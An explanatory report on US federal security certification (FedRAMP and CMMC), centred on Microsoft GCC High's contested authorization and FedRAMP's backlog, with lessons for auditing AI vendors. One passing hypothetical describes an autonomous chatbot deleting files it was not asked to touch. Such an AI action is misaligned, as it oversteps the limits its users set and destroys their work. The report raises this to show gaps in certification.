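# What FedRAMP and CMMC reveal about auditing AI vendors

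## How FedRAMP and CMMC work

The United States government makes two groups of suppliers prove that their computer systems are secure before it buys from them. Companies selling cloud services (software and computing power that customers reach over the internet) go through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, which has run since 2011. Companies supplying the Department of Defense are covered by the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, which the department created in 2020 and began to phase into its contracts in November 2025. Both programs were designed to have private firms do much of the inspecting, and the supplier being inspected hires and pays those firms.

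In an approach that can be called procurement-based assurance, the government requires companies that want to sell to it to provide independent evidence of security or safety. This doesn't require a general law regulating suppliers, because a company that dislikes the terms can sell to someone else. AI companies that want federal customers already have to deal with FedRAMP and CMMC, and the record of these programs is some of the best evidence on how a similar scheme for AI models would fare.

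### Why a buyer asks for certificates

The Department of Defense relies on about 200,000 companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. With so many suppliers, the department for years relied mostly on bidders' own statements that they met its security requirements. Government assessors checked those statements only in some instances, as the department acknowledged in *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the Federal Register rule that set up CMMC in its present form. The department created CMMC in response to a 2019 finding by its inspector general that contractors were not applying the requirements consistently.

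The department had its own auditors, but far too few. The 2020 version of the program covered at least 220,966 contractors and subcontractors, according to Nextgov's *Defense Department Certification Body Could Itself Conduct Audits Under Interim Rule* (2020). Officials concluded that only private assessors, under a nonprofit accreditation body, could handle that volume.

Dozens of agencies may want the same cloud service, such as an email system, and without a shared review each would have to examine the provider separately. FedRAMP addresses this duplication by letting many agencies use one assessment. A trade group official quoted in FedScoop's *Could a FedRAMP rehaul usher in the US government's AI age?* called the result "a license to participate", because a provider with one authorization can go on to sell to many agencies. However, a mistake in the shared assessment reaches every agency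 that relies on it.

### A traditional FedRAMP authorization

FedRAMP is replacing the process described here with a more automated one, FedRAMP 20x. The older process still matters because most existing authorizations came through it. FedRAMP will stop accepting new applications under the older process after June 11, 2027, but will keep existing approvals active until at least the end of 2028. Since the summer of 2026, the program has called its own approval a "certification" to distinguish it from the separate approval each agency gives, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). "Authorization" is still the more familiar word for the decision that agencies may use a service.

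The requirements come from NIST 800-53, a catalogue of security controls written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. A control is a single safeguard, such as encrypting stored data or removing a departed employee's access. The FedRAMP office adds further requirements, as the General Services Administration explains in *FedRAMP ATO Process*. A service has to satisfy hundreds of controls, and the number depends on whether the data it will hold is of low, moderate or high sensitivity.

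A provider first needs an agency willing to sponsor it, and finding one can take months or years, an industry representative told FedScoop. The provider may also pay for a readiness assessment beforehand, which FedRAMP's *Agency Authorization* guidance strongly recommends but does not require. After the provider and agency agree on a plan and hold a kickoff meeting, FedRAMP lists the product as "In Process" on its marketplace, a public catalogue of cloud services.

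The provider then writes a system security plan. It describes how the service meets each control and draws the authorization boundary, the line around the components that count as part of the service. A component outside the boundary may go untested even when the service cannot run without it.

A third-party assessment organization (3PAO), a private firm that FedRAMP recognizes as qualified, then tests the system. Its staff check the controls, validate scans for known weaknesses and try to break in. They then write a security assessment report, which ends with a recommendation. In an archived 2020 version of *Agency Authorization*, FedRAMP told providers to make no changes to the system during testing. This is a clear example of a point-in-time assessment, because the report describes the system as it was during testing and changes could resume afterward. The provider responds to the findings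 with a plan of action, a dated list of the weaknesses it has yet to fix.

The sponsoring agency reads all of this. Under FedRAMP's *Authorization* guidance, the 3PAO and the provider present the results to the agency's team, which can demand fixes or further tests, for example if the 3PAO never checked whether federal data was encrypted. When the agency is satisfied, a senior official signs an authorization to operate and thereby accepts the remaining risk on the agency's behalf.

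The package then goes to the FedRAMP office, where reviewers handle submissions in order of arrival. They check that the documents are complete and that every known weakness appears consistently across them, question the provider and the 3PAO, and send a recommendation to the program's leadership. Approval changes the marketplace listing to "FedRAMP Certified". The reviewers do not test the system again, so they can catch a vague security plan or something the 3PAO missed only by reading the documents.

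Any other agency can then request temporary access to the package, review it and issue its own authorization. FedRAMP's *Partners in the Authorization Process* states that the first agency's approval "is not a government-wide risk acceptance", and that the first agency does not monitor the service for other agencies. Every agency is supposed to read the monthly and annual security reports that the provider must supply, a process called continuous monitoring, and a 3PAO reassesses the system each year. Reuse saves money only if later agencies do less work than the first, so they have a strong incentive to rely on someone else's review even though they are formally responsible for their own risk.

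### The CMMC levels and phases

CMMC covers a supplier's own network, whereas FedRAMP covers a cloud product. CMMC mostly concerns controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is government information that the holder must protect even though it is not classified. A drawing of an aircraft part might qualify. Contractors holding CUI must meet the 110 requirements of a second NIST document, SP 800-171, which range from staff training to two-factor login. They have had to do so since 2017, as the think tank CSIS points out in *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*. So for most firms, CMMC only adds a check on whether they have the safeguards already required.

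How demanding the check is depends on the level, and GAO describes three:

- Level 1 covers firms that hold only routine contract information. They assess themselves every year against 15 basic requirements.
- Level 2 covers firms that hold CUI and applies all 110 requirements. Some of these firms assess themselves every three years. Those with defense-related CUI must instead bring in a private firm accredited for the purpose, a C3PAO, on the same three-year cycle.
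- Level 3 covers the most critical CUI. It adds 24 requirements aimed at sophisticated, persistent attackers, and the department's own assessment center does the work every three years.

At every level the company must also affirm each year that it still complies.

Both versions of CMMC Level 2 use the same 110 requirements and differ only in who verifies them. In one, the contractor scores itself and enters the result in a government database. In the other, an outside assessor called a C3PAO reads company policies and technical records, interviews employees and tests selected safeguards. The contractor chooses the C3PAO, and NASA SEWP, a federal purchasing program, tells companies they can "shop for" one on the accreditation body's online marketplace.

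A Level 2 contractor can pass conditionally with some requirements unmet, as long as it meets them within 180 days. The certificate lasts three years. Between assessments, the main safeguard is the contractor's yearly affirmation, which is enforced through the False Claims Act, a law that lets the government recover money from companies that made false statements to get paid. The law firm McGuireWoods advises that a contractor that vouches for security it does not have risks liability under the act, whether or not a C3PAO has assessed it.

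The department enforces CMMC through its contracts. The office buying a product or service decides which level the work needs, the contracting officer writes that level into the solicitation, and a bidder must hold it when the department makes the award. Subcontractors that receive the information must also hold a level.

The Department of Defense, which the administration also calls the Department of War, planned to introduce CMMC in four phases. Phase 1 began on November 10, 2025, with self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. Phase 2 was to make third-party (C3PAO) assessments mandatory for many Level 2 contracts in November 2026, Phase 3 was to add the government's Level 3 assessments in November 2027, and Phase 4 was to extend the program to every covered contract by November 2028. On July 13, 2026, the department suspended Phases 2 through 4, leaving self-assessments and selected government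 checks in force.

### Who pays, who decides and who bears the loss

The table sets the traditional FedRAMP route beside CMMC Level 2 as the department designed it, with an outside assessor.

| | FedRAMP | CMMC Level 2 with a C3PAO |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | NIST, with additions by the FedRAMP office | NIST |
| Who chooses and pays the assessor | The cloud provider | The contractor |
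| Who accredits the assessor | The FedRAMP office recognizes 3PAOs | The Cyber AB, a nonprofit under contract to the Department of Defense |
| Who decides | Each agency for its own use; the FedRAMP office for the marketplace listing | The C3PAO, which issues the certificate |
| Who bears the loss if the certificate is wrong | Agencies using the service, and the people whose data it holds | The Department of Defense, whose information an adversary may obtain |

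Under both FedRAMP and CMMC, the company seeking to pass chooses and pays the examiner, and whoever would be harmed by a wrong result does neither. FedRAMP does let an agency send its own verification team in place of a 3PAO, but most providers hire a recognized firm.

FedRAMP and CMMC differ in who decides whether a vendor passes. In FedRAMP, a 3PAO only makes a recommendation. An agency official and then the FedRAMP office read its report before the service is listed, so either could catch a lenient assessment. In CMMC, a C3PAO grants the certificate itself under *§ 170.9 CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)* in the eCFR, and no government official routinely reviews the finding before it takes effect.

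CMMC's safeguards are elsewhere. C3PAOs must follow the accreditation body's conflict-of-interest policies, and government assessors examine each C3PAO's own network before it can start work. Federal regulations also let the CMMC office investigate a certificate and order a government assessment, but only if someone with knowledge of the contractor's security casts doubt on the certificate.

### Four ways certification can fail

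Assessor capture means that an assessor softens its findings because it depends on the firm it assesses. This can happen without bribery: if clients can choose among assessors, strict ones tend to lose business to lenient ones, and assessors know this. The threat of losing accreditation, concern for reputation and, in FedRAMP, a second review by the government discourage leniency, but how well they do so is an empirical question.

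A backlog forms when more firms need assessing than assessors or reviewers can handle. FedRAMP's bottleneck has been the government's own review queue, while CMMC's is the supply of private assessors. The Defense Department knew from the start that it would have to build that supply slowly. In 2020 it expected to certify 1,110 companies in the first year, about half of one percent of those it meant to cover. An Oracle executive told FedScoop that agencies end up with older technology because the company keeps adding AI services to its commercial cloud while the government version waits in the queue. A long queue also pressures officials to approve pending applications or waive the requirement.

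Compliance is a heavier burden for small firms because its costs do not shrink with the size of the company. A supplier with 20 employees must meet the same 110 requirements as one with 20,000 but has far less revenue to pay for them. According to GAO, small businesses make up roughly three-quarters of the defense supply base. CSIS warns that critics of CMMC often fail to distinguish the cost of the outside assessment from the usually larger cost of meeting a security standard the firm was already bound to meet. Firms would still have to pay to meet that standard if the assessment were abolished.

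Drift is a gap between what the certificate describes and what the vendor does. It can open after the assessment, as the vendor changes its systems, or exist from the start because the vendor overstated its security and the assessor missed it. Repeated checks after approval help when systems change, but they do little about a false description if each check starts from the same paperwork. Under FedRAMP, vendors submit evidence monthly and are reassessed yearly, while CMMC allows three years between assessments, with only the company's own affirmation in the years between.

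Reducing some of these failures makes others worse. Deeper testing makes capture and drift harder to hide, but it also lengthens the queue and raises the price. A program that cuts costs by trusting vendors shortens the queue, but capture and drift become easier to hide.

### What the certificates mean for AI vendors

FedRAMP covers hosted AI models because they are cloud services. When a federal employee types a question into a chatbot, the text goes to computers that the vendor runs or rents, and the government wants to know who can read it there. As of early 2025, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had its own authorization. Agencies got OpenAI's models through Microsoft's government cloud and Anthropic's through partners including Amazon Web Services and Palantir, which were authorized. Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* that this had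 begun to change by November 2026. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, had become the first company fully certified under the new rules at the class closest to the old moderate level. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for Government held pilot certifications, and Anthropic had a product in the process. An AI company that handles CUI as a defense contractor or subcontractor also needs the CMMC level named in the contract.

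Neither program certifies how a model behaves. Brian Conrad, a former acting director of FedRAMP, told FedScoop that the program checks whether protections for federal data are in place, not whether the software works as intended. CMMC is similarly narrow. Its purpose, according to the eCFR, is to provide greater assurance that contractors will adequately safeguard government information. A chatbot with its encryption, access controls and logs in perfect order could pass either kind of review and still invent a court case in a memo for an agency lawyer. It could also help a user plan a cyberattack or, if it can act on its own, delete files it wasn't asked to touch. Checking for these behaviors is not part of a 3PAO's or C3PAO's job.

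The two subjects overlap a little. Controls that keep intruders out of a vendor's servers may also protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) if the weights sit inside the assessed boundary. But an assessor can determine whether a database is encrypted by examining it. Whether a model will refuse a dangerous request depends on how someone phrases it, what tools the model has, and which version the vendor is running that week.

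## Microsoft GCC High: authorized although reviewers could not assess it

An assessor can check whether data is encrypted only if the vendor shows where the data goes. FedRAMP's reviewers spent more than three years asking Microsoft for that information about Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a version of its Office 365 software for sensitive government data. They never got it in the detail they wanted, but FedRAMP authorized the product anyway on December 26, 2024. The Justice and Energy departments and defense contractors use GCC High for information whose loss could have what the government calls a "severe or catastrophic" effect.

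Most of what the public knows about the review comes from a March 2026 report by ProPublica, an investigative news organization. Its reporters obtained internal FedRAMP memos, emails and meeting minutes, and interviewed seven current and former government employees and contractors. Documents or named officials support most of the main dates and decisions. Much of the rest, including the claim that Microsoft's own assessors had private doubts, comes from unnamed former reviewers.

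### The Justice Department approves first

The Justice Department was the sponsoring agency. Some of its officials were nervous about moving court and law enforcement records onto a company's servers, and department policy allowed only US citizens to help run or maintain its systems without a waiver. Its IT specialists recommended GCC High because they believed it could meet these stricter needs. Microsoft hired a 3PAO to assess it, and the department then evaluated it separately. In early 2020 Melinda Rogers, the deputy chief information officer, approved GCC High and soon deployed it across the department.

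Her approval also put GCC High on FedRAMP's marketplace as "in process". Microsoft could point other buyers to a government listing before FedRAMP had begun its own review.

The package reached the FedRAMP office in April 2020, and the review took four years and eight months. According to FedRAMP's *Agency Authorization SAR Debrief Guidance* (2022), a review typically takes ten business days once it starts if the package has no significant quality problems.

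Microsoft had applied just as FedRAMP was becoming stricter. GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) examined how four agencies had authorized cloud services and found that none had consistently covered key elements such as security plans and summaries of test results. FedRAMP had approved many packages despite missing details, but a former reviewer told ProPublica that the office then began to examine new ones more closely. Officials at the four agencies blamed some of their shortcomings on unclear FedRAMP guidance, and Microsoft later made the same complaint.

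### The data-flow diagram

The reviewers soon noticed that GCC High's package lacked data-flow diagrams. A data-flow diagram traces information through a system and shows how the system protects it at each step. For an email service, it might show a message going from the user's browser to a front-end server, through a malware filter, into a mailbox database and on to a backup site. Software has to decrypt the message at some of those points to scan or index it, and an intruder who controls the server there can read it. A vendor may truthfully write in its security plan that it encrypts data in transit, but a reviewer who doesn't know the route can't tell whether that is true of every step.

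The diagram also helps show which components handle federal data, and therefore which ones the assessor should have tested. In its 2022 guidance, FedRAMP told providers that approving officials "rely heavily" on these diagrams to understand what they are authorizing and which risks they are accepting. One former reviewer told ProPublica that the request was a litmus test and that a vendor that could not produce the diagrams was not close to ready.

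The team first asked for diagrams covering each service in GCC High. Microsoft said this was too challenging, so the reviewers suggested starting with Exchange Online, the email service. Months later, Microsoft sent a white paper that discussed its encryption strategy but left out where along the route data was encrypted and decrypted. FedRAMP supplied a template showing the detail it expected, but the diagrams Microsoft sent back still weren't detailed enough. "We never got past Exchange," a former reviewer said. Members of the team said Amazon and Google routinely provided this kind of detail.

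John Bergin, the former Army official who became Microsoft's main contact with FedRAMP, said that something was always missing from the drawings "because there was no standard". A Microsoft spokesperson said that providers had to guess how much detail to show, and that the company found other ways to share the information.

FedRAMP's guidance partly supports Microsoft. In the May 2018 version, current when GCC High arrived, FedRAMP told providers only that they "should consider" diagramming four kinds of data flow as a best practice, and gave no instructions for marking encryption. In a draft revision dated July 2021, FedRAMP (2021) listed the minimum diagrams, each of which was to show everywhere that data was encrypted, everywhere it was not, and whether the encryption software had passed federal validation. In the 2022 guidance, FedRAMP required assessors to validate the encryption status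 of every data flow and told providers to fix unclear or incomplete diagrams before authorization. FedRAMP's instructions for kickoff meetings also require providers to follow its diagram guidance and offer illustrations that one agency drew to help them.

So Microsoft's complaint was reasonable for roughly the first year of the review and much weaker afterward, especially since FedRAMP had given it a template. Microsoft still had a point about scale, because the 2021 draft called for diagrams that addressed every component inside the authorization boundary without explaining how finely a provider should divide a system as large as Office 365.

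Microsoft may also have been unable to answer. Two people who helped build its cloud services for federal customers told ProPublica that its engineers had struggled for years to map the architecture. People familiar with the technology attributed this to decades-old code underneath the cloud products. Amazon and Google built their systems from the ground up, according to Tony Sager, a former National Security Agency computer scientist who worked with all three companies. A reviewer compared Microsoft's system to a "pile of spaghetti pies". Microsoft rejects that description but agrees that, because of its product range, it must continually work on "disentangling, isolating, and hardening" its systems.

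The difference matters because a vendor that is withholding a document will probably hand it over once the penalty is high enough, while a vendor that lacks the knowledge has to do expensive engineering first. AI developers are often in the second position, since they can diagram their servers but can't fully explain why a model produces a given answer. If a certification scheme requires an explanation that no developer can supply, its officials will have to either refuse every applicant or approve models without it.

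### FedRAMP ends the review, and Justice objects

Microsoft repeatedly returned months after a meeting with material that FedRAMP considered incomplete or irrelevant. During this period, there were two major attacks on federal systems. In 2020, Russian hackers stole data from several agencies, including the Justice Department, in part by exploiting a long-standing weakness in a Microsoft product. Former team members saw no change in Microsoft's approach afterward. In the summer of 2023, Chinese hackers broke into GCC, the cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud, and stole emails from the commerce secretary and other senior officials.

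FedRAMP had authorized GCC, so the White House's chief information security officer, Chris DeRusha, called Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director, for a briefing. Conrad concluded from the call that he should hold Microsoft to the same standards as everyone else, that the White House would back him, and that FedRAMP would take the blame if hackers got into a service it had approved. DeRusha confirmed the account.

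In October 2023 Conrad wrote to Microsoft that FedRAMP was ending the review. He wrote that his staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 "technical deep dive" sessions but still lacked the diagrams, and that Microsoft would have to start over if it wanted an authorization. A reviewer told Justice officials that FedRAMP was asking Microsoft only for what it had asked of other providers, and that the team had found a problem each time it managed to see inside one of Microsoft's black boxes.

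The 480 hours equal twelve weeks of full-time work for one person, spread over three and a half years. Much of the delay was therefore waiting, and FedRAMP shares responsibility for it. The office could have refused the package in 2021, when fewer customers depended on GCC High, but it set no deadline it was willing to enforce.

Microsoft fought the decision. According to an unnamed Justice official, Bergin complained that the delay was keeping the product from the market and urged the department to use its influence with FedRAMP. In December 2023 the parties met at the headquarters of the General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP. Rogers, by then Justice's chief information officer, sat beside Bergin, across from Conrad. Bergin interrupted a reviewer's presentation to argue that FedRAMP should simply accept the findings of the assessor and the Justice Department. Two attendees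 said Rogers backed him and criticized FedRAMP's work. Microsoft, which now employs Rogers, says she maintains that FedRAMP improperly dismissed her department's extensive evaluations.

Bergin did not dispute this account. He told ProPublica that evaluating security was the assessors' job, and that FedRAMP should have taken its objections to Kratos, the firm then assessing GCC High, because FedRAMP decides which firms may assess. If the agency that chooses the auditors won't accept their answers, he said, "that's not a 'me' problem". He had found a real inconsistency, since FedRAMP recognized Kratos as qualified but rejected its conclusions. But the government's second review exists to catch poor assessments, and it would be pointless if FedRAMP had to accept the assessor's findings.

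### A second team reaches the same conclusion

In the summer of 2024, a White House memorandum called on FedRAMP to conduct rigorous reviews and validate providers' "complex architectures and encryption schemes". FedRAMP (2024) announced Pete Waterman as its new permanent director that August. Within about a month, he restarted the GCC High review with a new team, according to ProPublica.

The new reviewers set aside the argument over diagrams and tried to examine Microsoft's evidence directly. They got through two of the many services in GCC High, Exchange Online and Teams. There they found problems they considered fundamental to managing risk, including how Microsoft scanned for weaknesses and how promptly it fixed them. They also found that Microsoft's security documents lacked the detail needed to make an informed decision about risk. In an internal summary, they reported a "lack of confidence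 in assessing the system's overall security posture".

When ProPublica read the findings to Bergin, he called them "pretty damning" and said he would associate such language with a rejection. A Microsoft spokesperson said the company "never received this feedback" from FedRAMP. If so, FedRAMP kept its most serious criticism from the company that would have had to fix the problems.

The team still recommended approval. The reviewers wrote that turning Microsoft down "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H", and they judged an authorization with continued government oversight the "better value". In a cover report, FedRAMP listed the product's deficiencies, told agencies that the product carried unknown risks, and urged them to study the package carefully and take their questions to Microsoft.

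Few agencies were likely to manage that, because most have less time and expertise than FedRAMP's specialists, who had failed to understand the product after years of trying. GSA now says that FedRAMP's role is to ensure that agencies have enough information to decide whether a service is secure enough, not to decide for them. GCC High fell short of that more modest standard too, since one of the second team's main complaints was a lack of information.

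Microsoft disputes this account. Paul Lorimer, a corporate vice president, called the reporting flawed. Lorimer (2026) wrote in *Built on Trust* that agencies, accredited assessors and FedRAMP had given GCC High a "comprehensive and exhaustive technical review". He said that Microsoft had supplied extensive technical material and that the remaining items were covered by action plans with continued oversight, which he described as standard practice. Ordinary FedRAMP authorizations do include such plans. But the final review reached only two services, so "exhaustive" could be accurate only if the assessors and the Justice Department had thoroughly examined the others, and how confident the assessors themselves were is disputed.

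### The assessors Microsoft paid

Coalfire assessed GCC High first, and Kratos later took over. Microsoft hired and paid both firms. According to one former reviewer quoted by ProPublica, both firms told FedRAMP privately in 2020 that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed from Microsoft for a sufficient assessment.

They could do so because FedRAMP had set up a confidential channel for assessors and encouraged them to pass on criticism they were unwilling to raise with their clients or put in official reports. People who worked with the program said the channel revealed problems the government might never have heard about otherwise, but conceded that it undermined the idea of an independent assessor. An agency official who read only the formal report would not have known about the doubts.

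Coalfire declined to answer ProPublica's questions. Kratos stands by its assessment and recommendation, and "absolutely refutes" the suggestion that it would approve a product it couldn't fully vet. It says Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams and that its own conversations with FedRAMP were ordinary collaboration. Microsoft says it knows of no back-channeling and that none would have been needed because it was cooperating. Kratos's account of the diagrams contradicts the reviewer's, and FedRAMP's later actions fit the reviewer's better, since Conrad wrote in an October 2023 email that the diagrams were still missing.

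FedRAMP also put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can lead to a loss of accreditation. The former reviewer said the office thought Kratos should push back harder on Microsoft. Kratos disagreed with the action but gave some of its assessors more training.

In August 2025, seven months before publishing its account of the review, ProPublica quoted an unnamed former Microsoft employee who had worked with Kratos on several FedRAMP reviews as saying, "You're paying for the outcome you want." Kratos "vehemently denies" that its services are pay-for-play, and points out that an independent nonprofit accredits it and audits its impartiality. A former GSA official compared the arrangement to a restaurant hiring its own health inspector. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026), by the reporter on the 2026 investigation, lists assessors' dependence on their clients among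 three cautionary tales for agencies now adopting AI.

GSA told ProPublica that the payment arrangement creates no "inherent conflict of interest" when professional auditors act ethically and do what their contracts require. It also said that an assessor with a concern should record it as a formal finding so that the provider can fix the problem. But GSA is assuming that auditors will act ethically even when a harsh finding could lose them a client. FedRAMP had acknowledged that some would not, by inviting assessors to report in confidence what they would not put in writing.

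FedRAMP's procedure makes a negative verdict even less likely to reach an agency. Under the 2022 guidance, if the assessor has not recommended authorization, FedRAMP postpones the assessor's debriefing of the agency until the provider has fixed the problems that prevented the recommendation. This spares officials from reading about systems that aren't ready. It also means that every assessor who reaches the debriefing has recommended authorization, so the agency learns almost nothing from the recommendation itself.

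FedRAMP also criticized assessors other than Kratos. At a strategy session in fiscal year 2024, it told assessment firms that their deliverables were persistently below its standards for documentation quality and testing accuracy. Deference to paying clients could explain these problems, but so could inexperienced staff or rushed schedules.

### Use during the review

FedRAMP's rules let agencies use GCC High during the review. Other agencies took the Justice Department's approval as a sign that the product met federal standards and adopted it. It also spread through the defense industry, where customers included Boeing. The Department of Defense required its contractors' cloud products to meet FedRAMP standards, and Microsoft marketed GCC High as meeting them. As the review dragged on, some contractors began to worry that they were violating their contracts, and defense officials called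 FedRAMP to ask about the stalemate.

Each new customer made a rejection more disruptive. In April 2020 it would mainly have embarrassed one department. By late 2024 it would have left several agencies using an email system that FedRAMP had rejected, and it could have put defense contractors out of compliance. Moving a large organization to new email and document software is slow and costly, and the Justice Department considered the old government-run data centers no safer. Microsoft wanted the authorization but had less reason to hurry, because it was already making many of the sales that are supposed to require it.

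AI products could spread in the same way. After the cyberattacks of the early 2020s, technology companies gave the government some "free" security upgrades, and Dudley reports that the Trump administration is taking a similar approach to AI. An agency that builds its work around a free or discounted model before anyone has evaluated it will find it hard to act on an unfavorable evaluation.

The sponsor had its own reasons to want approval. Rogers had won praise for modernizing her department's technology, partly by deploying GCC High. If FedRAMP refused the product and hackers later got into it, she would be the official who had accepted the risk. Eric Mill, then GSA's executive director for cloud strategy, told ProPublica that staff thought she "was not willing to put heat to Microsoft". FedRAMP relies on the sponsoring agency to press the vendor for fixes, but once the agency has deployed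 the product, it shares the vendor's interest in a favorable result. The Justice Department also prosecutes vendors that lie about their security, as in its 2025 indictment of a former Accenture employee. A case over GCC High would have required it to investigate a product it had approved itself.

Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025. It also hired Lisa Monaco as president of global affairs after she left government in January 2025. As deputy attorney general, Monaco had launched a Justice Department initiative against contractors that misrepresent their cybersecurity. The company says that both hires complied with all ethics rules, that hiring Rogers had "absolutely no connection" to GCC High, and that Monaco does not work on federal contracts. No public evidence shows that the prospect of a job influenced either of them, and Rogers's stake in her earlier decision is enough to explain her position.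 Still, officials who expect to work in the industry may be reluctant to antagonize companies in it, and an outsider can rarely tell whether that affected a particular decision.

Microsoft's paying its own assessors seems to explain the smaller part of this failure. If the former reviewer is right, FedRAMP heard the assessors' doubts in 2020, and its own staff reached similar conclusions twice. The people who approved GCC High in 2024 did so because too many customers already depended on it, although they could not get the information they needed. They were not misled by a lenient report. An assessor paid by the government would have lacked the same documents.

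Client payment probably mattered most at the start. If Coalfire or Kratos had formally declined to recommend the product before the Justice Department deployed it, the department could have easily dropped it. It is unclear whether either firm had doubts that early. One case also can't show how much client payment softens assessments in general. Experiments on auditors' pay are better evidence for that.

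### The engineers in China

While FedRAMP was asking about encryption, Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain government cloud systems. Burke (2025), in *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers*, described how this worked for the Department of Defense, which bars foreigners from its most sensitive data. The engineers sent instructions to "digital escorts", US personnel with security clearances, who carried them out on the systems for them. Many escorts lacked the technical skill to judge what they were doing. An engineer who helped develop the arrangement said that if a harmful script had a harmless name, the escorts "would have no idea".

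Microsoft said it had disclosed the practice to the government. ProPublica then obtained the 125-page security plan Microsoft had submitted to the Defense Department's IT agency in February 2025. About two-thirds of the way through, Microsoft explains that a screened operator escorts "non-screened personnel" when they need access. The plan does not mention that those personnel included foreigners working abroad, or that the escorts could be contractors from a staffing company. The agency accepted the plan. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department, had never heard of the escorts before the reporting. He called the situation a case of "not asking the perfect question to the vendor".

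Microsoft used the same arrangement in GCC High, which the Justice Department had chosen partly because of the department's rule about US citizens. Microsoft acknowledged to ProPublica that the written security plan it gave the department did not mention foreign engineers, but said it had told Justice officials about them before 2020. An unnamed Justice employee said officials learned about the engineers from ProPublica's reporting.

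The data-flow diagrams would probably not have exposed any of this. The minimum list in the 2021 draft includes a diagram of how a provider's support staff log in, but nothing about who they are or where they are located. FedRAMP named controls on foreign nationals as an example of a requirement that individual agencies might add. The Justice and Defense departments were therefore responsible for checking compliance with the citizenship rules, and both relied on what Microsoft told them.

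The assessor, Kratos, was better placed to notice, since Microsoft told ProPublica that it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. Kratos said its work determines whether a vendor has documented its security controls accurately. It did not answer when asked whether its assessors knew that the unscreened workers could be foreigners. Microsoft's description of the escorts could have passed a check for accuracy, because the problem was what the company had left out. Yearly reassessments against the same plan would have missed the omission too.

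Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers on Defense Department systems after the first report in July 2025, and later on government systems generally. It says it monitored the escorted sessions tightly and protected them with other layers of security. The Defense Department said in August 2025 that it had finished investigating contractors' use of foreign personnel, but it would not describe the actions it was considering. It did not rule out letting engineers from some foreign countries keep supporting its systems under escort, with permission to view but not change them.

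## The FedRAMP backlog and how it was cleared

When FedRAMP restarted its review of GCC High in the fall of 2024, nearly 90 cloud services were waiting for its approval. FedRAMP (2025) later wrote that it had begun fiscal year 2025, which started that October, as "a program operating in crisis". Final approval took more than a year on average and sometimes almost two. Twelve months later FedRAMP declared the backlog eliminated, although it had lost most of its staff and half its budget in the meantime. It cleared the backlog by putting more people on reviews and by checking less.

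### How the queue formed

FedRAMP had completed just over 350 authorizations in 13 years, or about 27 a year. The pace had picked up by the 2020s, but in July 2025 the program reported an average of fewer than 50 a year over the previous five years (FedRAMP, 2025).

Until around the end of 2023, a vendor without an agency sponsor could apply to the Joint Authorization Board (JAB), which consisted of the chief information officers of the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security and GSA. The board then stopped taking on work before its intended replacement, in which FedRAMP itself would approve services, existed. The House Oversight Committee (2024) complained in a letter that the administration had "created a bottleneck" by closing one route before opening another, and had left vendors who had already invested in the process with no clear way to proceed. Outsiders also pressed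 FedRAMP to devote all its resources to the few vendors the board had abandoned.

Without the JAB, every new vendor needed an agency to sponsor it, and agencies had little reason to volunteer for work that others could reuse. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, wrote in July 2024 that many agencies struggled to sponsor even one new service a year, and that several sponsored none of the services they used. FedRAMP itself estimated that a vendor that found a sponsor would need two to three years to get through the whole process.

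Services that were already authorized also created work. A vendor had to file a significant change request before making a major change to its product, and approval took 4 to 12 months, according to a December 2023 complaint by the Business Software Alliance. A few overburdened agency security teams handled these requests, so a delay at one agency could keep a new feature from all the others. The requests were separate from the 90-service queue, but they presumably left the same teams less time to sponsor new services. In 2025 FedRAMP began letting vendors notify agencies of changes instead of asking permission.

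### The arithmetic of the wait

In a steady queue, the average wait in years is the number of applicants waiting divided by the number finished each year. More than 75 services were waiting in the summer of 2024, and FedRAMP finished 49 that fiscal year, according to Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025). That works out to about a year and a half. By October nearly 90 were waiting and FedRAMP planned to complete 50 in the coming year, so the last service in line could expect to wait about 22 months. FedRAMP's guidance promised a review in ten business days, but that period didn't begin until the review started.

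New applications added to the backlog. Vendors submitted 67 packages in fiscal 2023, a record at the time, while FedRAMP was finishing fewer than 50 a year. In fiscal 2025 they submitted 69 in the first ten months, a rate of about 83 a year. If FedRAMP had completed only the 50 it planned, the queue would have grown to about 120 by October 2025, and the wait to nearly two and a half years.

### What cleared it

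FedRAMP completed 144 authorizations in fiscal 2025, almost three times the previous year's total, and cut its final review to under 30 days. The older process produced 131 of these authorizations, and the other 13 were pilot approvals under FedRAMP 20x. The 30 days exclude the time a vendor spends finding a sponsor, writing its security plan and going through the 3PAO's tests.

In August 2025, GSA (2025) credited FedRAMP 20x with the faster times, but the dates don't fit. GSA announced 20x in March 2025 and the first four pilot approvals came in July, by which time FedRAMP had authorized 114 services the old way. FedRAMP itself dates the turning point to December 2024, before the change of administration. It dropped most of its other work and moved nearly its entire staff onto the queue. Its governing board also cleared the way for reviewers to ask the narrower question of whether agencies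 had the information they needed to decide about risk. FedRAMP says it had until then been "trying to eliminate all risk".

The two changes came together, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects, but the change in headcount is a clue. FedRAMP's staff fell from 80 in January 2025 to 20 in July. Yet over those six months it authorized more than 100 services, compared with fewer than 20 in the four months before, roughly quadrupling its monthly output.

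Reassigning staff to the queue could explain all of that only if very few of the 80 had been reviewing packages before. Some certainly had other jobs, since FedRAMP had been spending millions of dollars on a government-wide compliance platform that it came to think would fail. Some packages may also have been nearly finished after waiting a year or more. Still, it seems likely that reviewers were spending much less time on each package because they had a narrower question to answer.

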